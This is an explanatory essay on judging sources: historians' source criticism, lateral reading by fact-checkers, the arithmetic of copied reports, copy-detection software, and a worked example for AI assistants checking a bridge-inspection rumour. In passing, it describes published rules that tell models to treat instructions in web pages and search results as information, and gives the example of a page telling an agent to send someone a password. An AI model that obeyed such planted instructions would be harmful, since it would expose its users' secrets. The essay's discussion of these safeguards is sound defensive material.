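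They also rejected detail as a test of accuracy. Precise detail impresses inexperienced readers, they wrote, but may show only that the author has a good imagination. They advised readers to be more suspicious of more dramatic stories. That would have been good advice for readers of the food-delivery post.

Langlois and Seignobos objected to sorting authors into good and bad and then believing everything the good ones wrote. A reporter may have seen a fire but only guessed its cause, so a historian judges each statement separately. When only one source supports a statement, the historian should attribute it to that source rather than present it as fact.

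### How fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar site

Fact-checkers often have minutes to judge a document that a historian could study for months. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud.

In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names, with up to five minutes for each site. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

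The other task was about minimumwage.com, which argues against raising wages. The site names the Employment Policies Institute as its parent and describes it as a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan research. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not found the institute by then got a hint and up to three more minutes.

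| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for minimumwage.com before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who eventually found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The times leave out two historians and nine students who never left the College's first page.

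The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving a site almost at once and opening new browser tabs to see what others said about it. One searched for the College's name after eight seconds on its page. He read the Wikipedia entry, which linked to a Boston Globe story and other reports, and returned to the article after 80 seconds. He then recognised the phrase "no group should be singled out" as an argument against programmes that protect gay students.

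Most historians and students also left the College's first page at some point, but seven of the ten historians never looked into the organisation behind it, and only one student did so in the way the fact-checkers had. The others relied largely on the site itself. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several took them as a reason to trust it. Students mentioned the abstract, the headings and the amount of information, and 60% of them judged the College's site more reliable. These are mostly effort cues, and they misled educated people years before ChatGPT.

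The groups were small, and both tasks involved a site that hid something a quick search could reveal. Lateral reading would help less with an honest site that nobody has written about. But the results show that knowing source criticism is not enough, because most of the historians asked who was behind a web page late or not at all.

People can learn lateral reading. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, describes a randomised trial with about 500 students at six high schools in one American district. Half had six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and related skills, and the rest had their usual government classes. The trained students doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half the possible points. Google's charitable arm paid for the study.

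The lessons also taught students to trust reliable sites that look untrustworthy. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, includes a lesson plan in which a teacher first judges the Against Malaria Foundation by its simple design, short bullet points and requests for money. The students then search for the charity and learn that GiveWell, which rates charities, considers it highly cost-effective. Because of an earlier trial run with 441 students, the team had decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

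A larger Canadian programme reached 2,278 students. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues could compare 316 of them with 287 students who had the same teachers but did not take the programme.

### When the other pages may be fake too

Lateral reading depends on other sites being trustworthy. The fact-checkers could rely on pages from Wikipedia, newspapers and watchdog groups, which nobody had fabricated to mislead them. A deceiver can now generate a false report along with news stories about it, reviews of its publisher and a biography of its author.

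In 2017, a historian searched for minimumwage.com with a space between the first two words, and every result came from the organisation she was trying to investigate. Adding the word "conservative" did not help, so she gave up and returned to the site. An AI agent that runs a search like this may count the organisation's own pages as confirmation of the site's claims.

Some checks lose most of their value when pages are easy to fabricate, because a deceiver can supply the evidence they rely on. These include reading a site's description of itself, counting the results that agree, and looking for praise on unfamiliar sites.

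Other checks still work because they use sources the deceiver does not control. An assistant can open a regulator's register at an address it already knows, look for an established newspaper's report on the newspaper's own site, or find an archived copy made before anyone had a reason to lie. One fact-checker found a New York Times reporter's account of visiting the Employment Policies Institute and seeing no evidence of an office. To fake that account, a deceiver would have had to mislead the reporter or tamper with the newspaper's site.

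The assistant should therefore check where each chain of links ends. If it ends only at other unknown sites, opening ten more of them adds little, and the assistant should tell the user that it found no confirmation. This can disadvantage a new local organisation, which may have no coverage anywhere else, but it is more accurate than calling the organisation either trustworthy or fake.

### How much three matching reports prove

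Langlois and Seignobos warned against deciding between versions of a text by majority. Suppose 18 of 20 manuscripts have one wording and two have another. If 17 of the 18 derive from the eighteenth, the majority wording has only one independent source. Historians recognise such copies by their shared mistakes, because several scribes are unlikely to make the same error in the same place by chance.

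Similarly, two accounts of an event that give the same details in the same order probably have one origin, because witnesses notice different things. Agreement on a few points is more convincing when the accounts otherwise differ. Langlois and Seignobos also told historians not to treat reports as independent until they had reason to.

A calculation supports their caution. Suppose each source would report a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Three independent reports have a joint ratio of

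0.6³ / 0.2³ = 0.216 / 0.008 = 27.

If two of the sources simply copied the third, the ratio is still 3. If there is a 50% chance that all three reports share one origin, it is

(0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.408 / 0.104 = 3.9.

The answer is much lower than 15, the midpoint between 3 and 27. Three independent sources would rarely all report a false claim, so when the claim is false, three matching reports nearly always come from copying.

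| Chance that the three reports share one origin | Joint likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 96% |
| 1% | 22 | 96% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 90% |
| 25% | 5.6 | 85% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 80% |
| 100% | 3 | 75% |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the joint ratio by about two-thirds. More reports don't solve the problem, because if there is a 50% chance that they share one origin, ten matching reports give a ratio of 3.03, lower than three would. Ten independent sources would all report even a true claim only 0.6% of the time, so complete agreement mostly suggests copying.

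The calculation assumes that the shared origin is an ordinary source, which is more likely to report true claims than false ones. A deceiver may publish the claim on three sites whether or not it is true. If there is a 50% chance of that, the ratio falls to

(0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.008 + 0.5) = 1.2,

and the three reports are almost worthless.

### Software that detects copying and scores sites

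Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava turned the rule about shared mistakes into a program in 2009. It compares the facts on websites, so it can find a copy even after someone has reworded it.

Suppose two sites each get 80% of their facts right, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites work independently, they give the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 10). If one site copies 80% of its facts from the other, this rises to 16.1%:

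| What the two sites do | Independent sites | One copies 80% of its facts | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Give the same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40 |
| Give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is therefore far better evidence of copying than one shared truth. But the program needs the right answer to identify a mistake, and it can't safely choose the right answer by vote without estimating which sites copy from which. So it starts with a provisional vote, estimates each site's accuracy and copying, then votes again with less weight on copied facts. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

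The method is weaker for yes-or-no claims, which have only one wrong answer. In the example, the ratio for a shared wrong answer would drop from 40 to 4.2. A deceiver can also vary the minor details on each site so that the only shared mistake is the main lie. Developers would then need other signs of a common owner, such as a shared advertising account.

In 2015, Dong and other Google researchers described Knowledge-Based Trust, which scores a website by how accurate its facts are rather than by the links to it. Software extracts simple statements from pages, such as a person's nationality, and compares them with those on other pages and in existing databases. The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages.

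Extraction software also makes mistakes, which accounts for much of the difficulty. Suppose 76 of 100 extracted facts look correct, but the software misread 20 of the 100. If all 20 misreadings look like errors, the site was right about 76 of the other 80 facts, or 95%. Knowledge-Based Trust estimates the site's errors and the software's errors together by comparing several extraction programs across many sites.

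The scores differed greatly from PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. An assistant or a training pipeline could use this kind of source record, but the method has two weaknesses. It can't score a claim that other pages haven't covered yet. A deceiver can also fill a site with thousands of correct facts copied from an encyclopedia, earn a high score and then add one lie. Developers could partly prevent this by giving no credit for easily copied facts and by keeping a separate score for each subject.

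### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI prescribe

Google pays thousands of people to rate web pages according to public guidelines. Their ratings do not directly change a page's search ranking, but Google uses them to evaluate its ranking systems. The 2025 edition of the guidelines lists effort as a sign of quality, along with originality and talent or skill. Raters should consider how much work a person put into the content and give the lowest rating to pages copied or generated with little effort and little added value.

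Raters usually can't observe the work, so this rule encourages them to judge by appearance. It may be good at catching careless spam, which is one of its purposes, but a polished forgery can look like the product of weeks of work. The guidelines also contain a better rule, which is to find out what independent sources say about a site and not rely on the site's own claims. This is essentially lateral reading. A company that trains an automatic rater on these judgements should check which of the two rules the automatic rater has learned.

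The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and search results as information rather than orders. It also asks for appropriate scepticism towards low-quality or unreliable websites, but does not explain how to recognise them. A model that judges quality by polish would be sceptical of the wrong pages.

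The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, give text from web pages and other tools no authority by default, so a model should not obey instructions it finds there. This protects users from a page that tells an agent to send someone a password. It protects them less from a page that states a false fact, because the agent can believe the page without obeying any instruction.

Both companies also ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. These documents state principles rather than a procedure for tracing claims, though the companies may teach more detailed, unpublished methods in training.

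### One question, worked through

Suppose that on 20 November someone asks an assistant whether the road bridge in Ellsby, an invented town, failed its October safety inspection. The assistant finds these pages:

| Page | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's forum post | 30 October | Workers have put steel props under the bridge and closed a lane |
| Anonymous blog post of 2,000 words | 3 November | The bridge failed, one girder has a 43 mm crack, and the county is hiding the report |
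| Three news sites | 4–5 November | The same story, with the 43 mm crack and the same misspelling of a contractor's name |
| Local newspaper | 6 November | A named county official confirms the lane closure, calls it maintenance and won't discuss the inspection |
| County inspection register | 15 November | The bridge passed last year, and there is no October result yet |

The assistant begins by identifying the one claim the user asked about, the inspection result. The blog post also makes claims about the crack and the county's behaviour, and any of these claims could be true without the others.

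Next, it traces where each report came from. The three news sites published after the blog and share its figure and misspelling, so they probably copied the blog. The forum post is older than the blog post and describes something different. The newspaper spoke directly to the county.

The assistant now has only one source, the blog, that directly supports the claim that the bridge failed. The forum post and the newspaper independently support the claim that a lane was closed. The closure is indirect evidence of a failure because props and closures are more common after a bridge fails.

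An example with invented numbers shows why the count matters. Suppose 5% of bridges fail an inspection, so the starting odds of failure are 1 to 19. Suppose props and a lane closure are six times as likely after a failure as after a pass, and an anonymous post like this one is twice as likely. The odds become 12 to 19, a 39% chance that the bridge failed. If the assistant treated the three copies as independent and doubled the odds again for each, it would get 96 to 19, or 83%. The blogger may also have seen the props and invented the rest, in which case the post adds no evidence and the chance is 24%.

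The assistant then looks for the primary record, here the inspection report or the register. Last year's pass does not contradict a failure this October. *DRNOISE* applies the same standard, counting a record as a refutation only if it concerns the same things, period and conditions as the claim. The missing October result is not evidence against the failure either if the county usually takes 60 days to publish. If the result were still missing in January, that would be more suspicious.

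It also asks who would lose by lying. The official gave his name and could lose his job over a false statement about safety, but he has not denied that the bridge failed. The blogger is anonymous and has nothing to lose. The resident is also anonymous, but would have had little reason to invent props that any neighbour could look for.

How much further to check depends on the stakes. Another check is worthwhile if

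chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the check.

A driver who only wants to avoid delays already knows that a lane is closed. But with even a 24% chance of a failed inspection, a school that sends buses over the bridge should call the county's engineer, and perhaps use another route until it gets an answer.

Finally, the assistant states what remains uncertain. It can answer that a lane is closed, that the county calls this maintenance, and that one anonymous author, copied by three sites, claims the bridge failed. It should add that the October result is unpublished and that the register would settle the question. This answer is more useful than "yes", "no" or a general warning about misinformation.

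Researchers have tested some of these steps on AI systems, but not the whole procedure:

| Step | Tests on AI systems |
|---|---|
| Identify the claim | Partly, when a second agent checked finished reports claim by claim |
| Trace origins | Little evidence from the open web |
| Count independent lines | Yes, when the text states where each report came from |
| Find the primary record | Yes, in a closed collection of invented records |
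| Ask who would lose by lying | Partly, since disclosing a conflict of interest barely changed models' estimates |
| Scale checking to the stakes | Not directly |
| Report remaining doubt | Partly, when models could answer that a question had no answer |

Finding the primary record has the most encouraging evidence. In *DRNOISE*, an instruction to do so greatly improved GPT-5.4's answers. Judging whether an observer could have known the fact looks harder for models. In their main scenarios, Zhang and colleagues varied whether a record fully identified the thing it described or left out part of the identifier. This changed models' choices by at most 15.1 percentage points, while the observers' track records had a far larger effect in some models.

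Developers should also test the procedure on true claims, because an assistant that demands a primary record for everything would reject many correct answers.

### Objections to the procedure

An assistant that answers millions of questions doesn't need all seven steps for most of them. The fact-checkers were also faster than the people who read carefully. They took 51 seconds on average to find the institute behind minimumwage.com, while historians took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. An assistant could likewise save effort by tracing a story's origin before reading five copies of it.

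Training pipelines process too many pages to apply all seven steps to each one. Developers can instead score sites and detect copies in bulk, though some false claims will still get through.

Another objection is that looking up a source's reputation amounts to deferring to established institutions. The American College of Pediatricians (2023) criticised Wineburg and McGrew's study for the "obvious and admitted bias of its authors" and noted that the working paper had not gone through peer review. A later version appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2019.

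The charge of bias has some bearing on the bullying task, because Wineburg and McGrew decided which conclusions about the two organisations deserved points. It matters much less for minimumwage.com, because Berman and Company ran the site whatever one thinks about wages. The fact-checkers did far better on that task too.

Knowing who runs a site doesn't settle whether its claims are true. The College could be right about a particular fact that the Academy gets wrong. People who learn lateral reading may also end up asking only which side a source is on. To avoid both mistakes, an assistant can use reputation to decide what to check first, then judge each claim by its evidence. This is consistent with Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should follow evidence and sound reasoning even when they conflict with official scientific or government bodies. Bernheim warns that historians should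 treat their own prejudices as a source of error, and developers should do the same with preferences that a model learned in training.

Institutions deserve the least deference when a claim accuses them. In the Ellsby case, the county controls the inspection report and has a reason to delay it. An assistant that accepted only official records would have to wait for the county to admit the failure, so it should also look for evidence the county does not control, such as the props.

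The procedure could also treat anonymous witnesses unfairly, because the assistant considers what a source would lose by lying, and anonymous sources seem to risk nothing. But honest witnesses also have reasons to hide their names. Suppose 80% of real whistleblowers and 90% of hoaxers are anonymous. The likelihood ratio for a real whistleblower over a hoaxer is then 0.8 / 0.9 = 0.89, so anonymity should barely lower the assistant's confidence that a source is genuine. A rule that discarded all anonymous posts would exclude 80% of the real whistleblowers.

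Anonymity makes it harder to check an author's competence, motives and past record. An assistant can often check parts of the story instead, as with the props, and give more weight to a witness whose identity a reporter has confirmed privately. If it can't check anything, it can still mention a serious accusation as one anonymous person's claim. Even that could harm an innocent person named in the post, so it may be better to leave the name out until someone finds more evidence.
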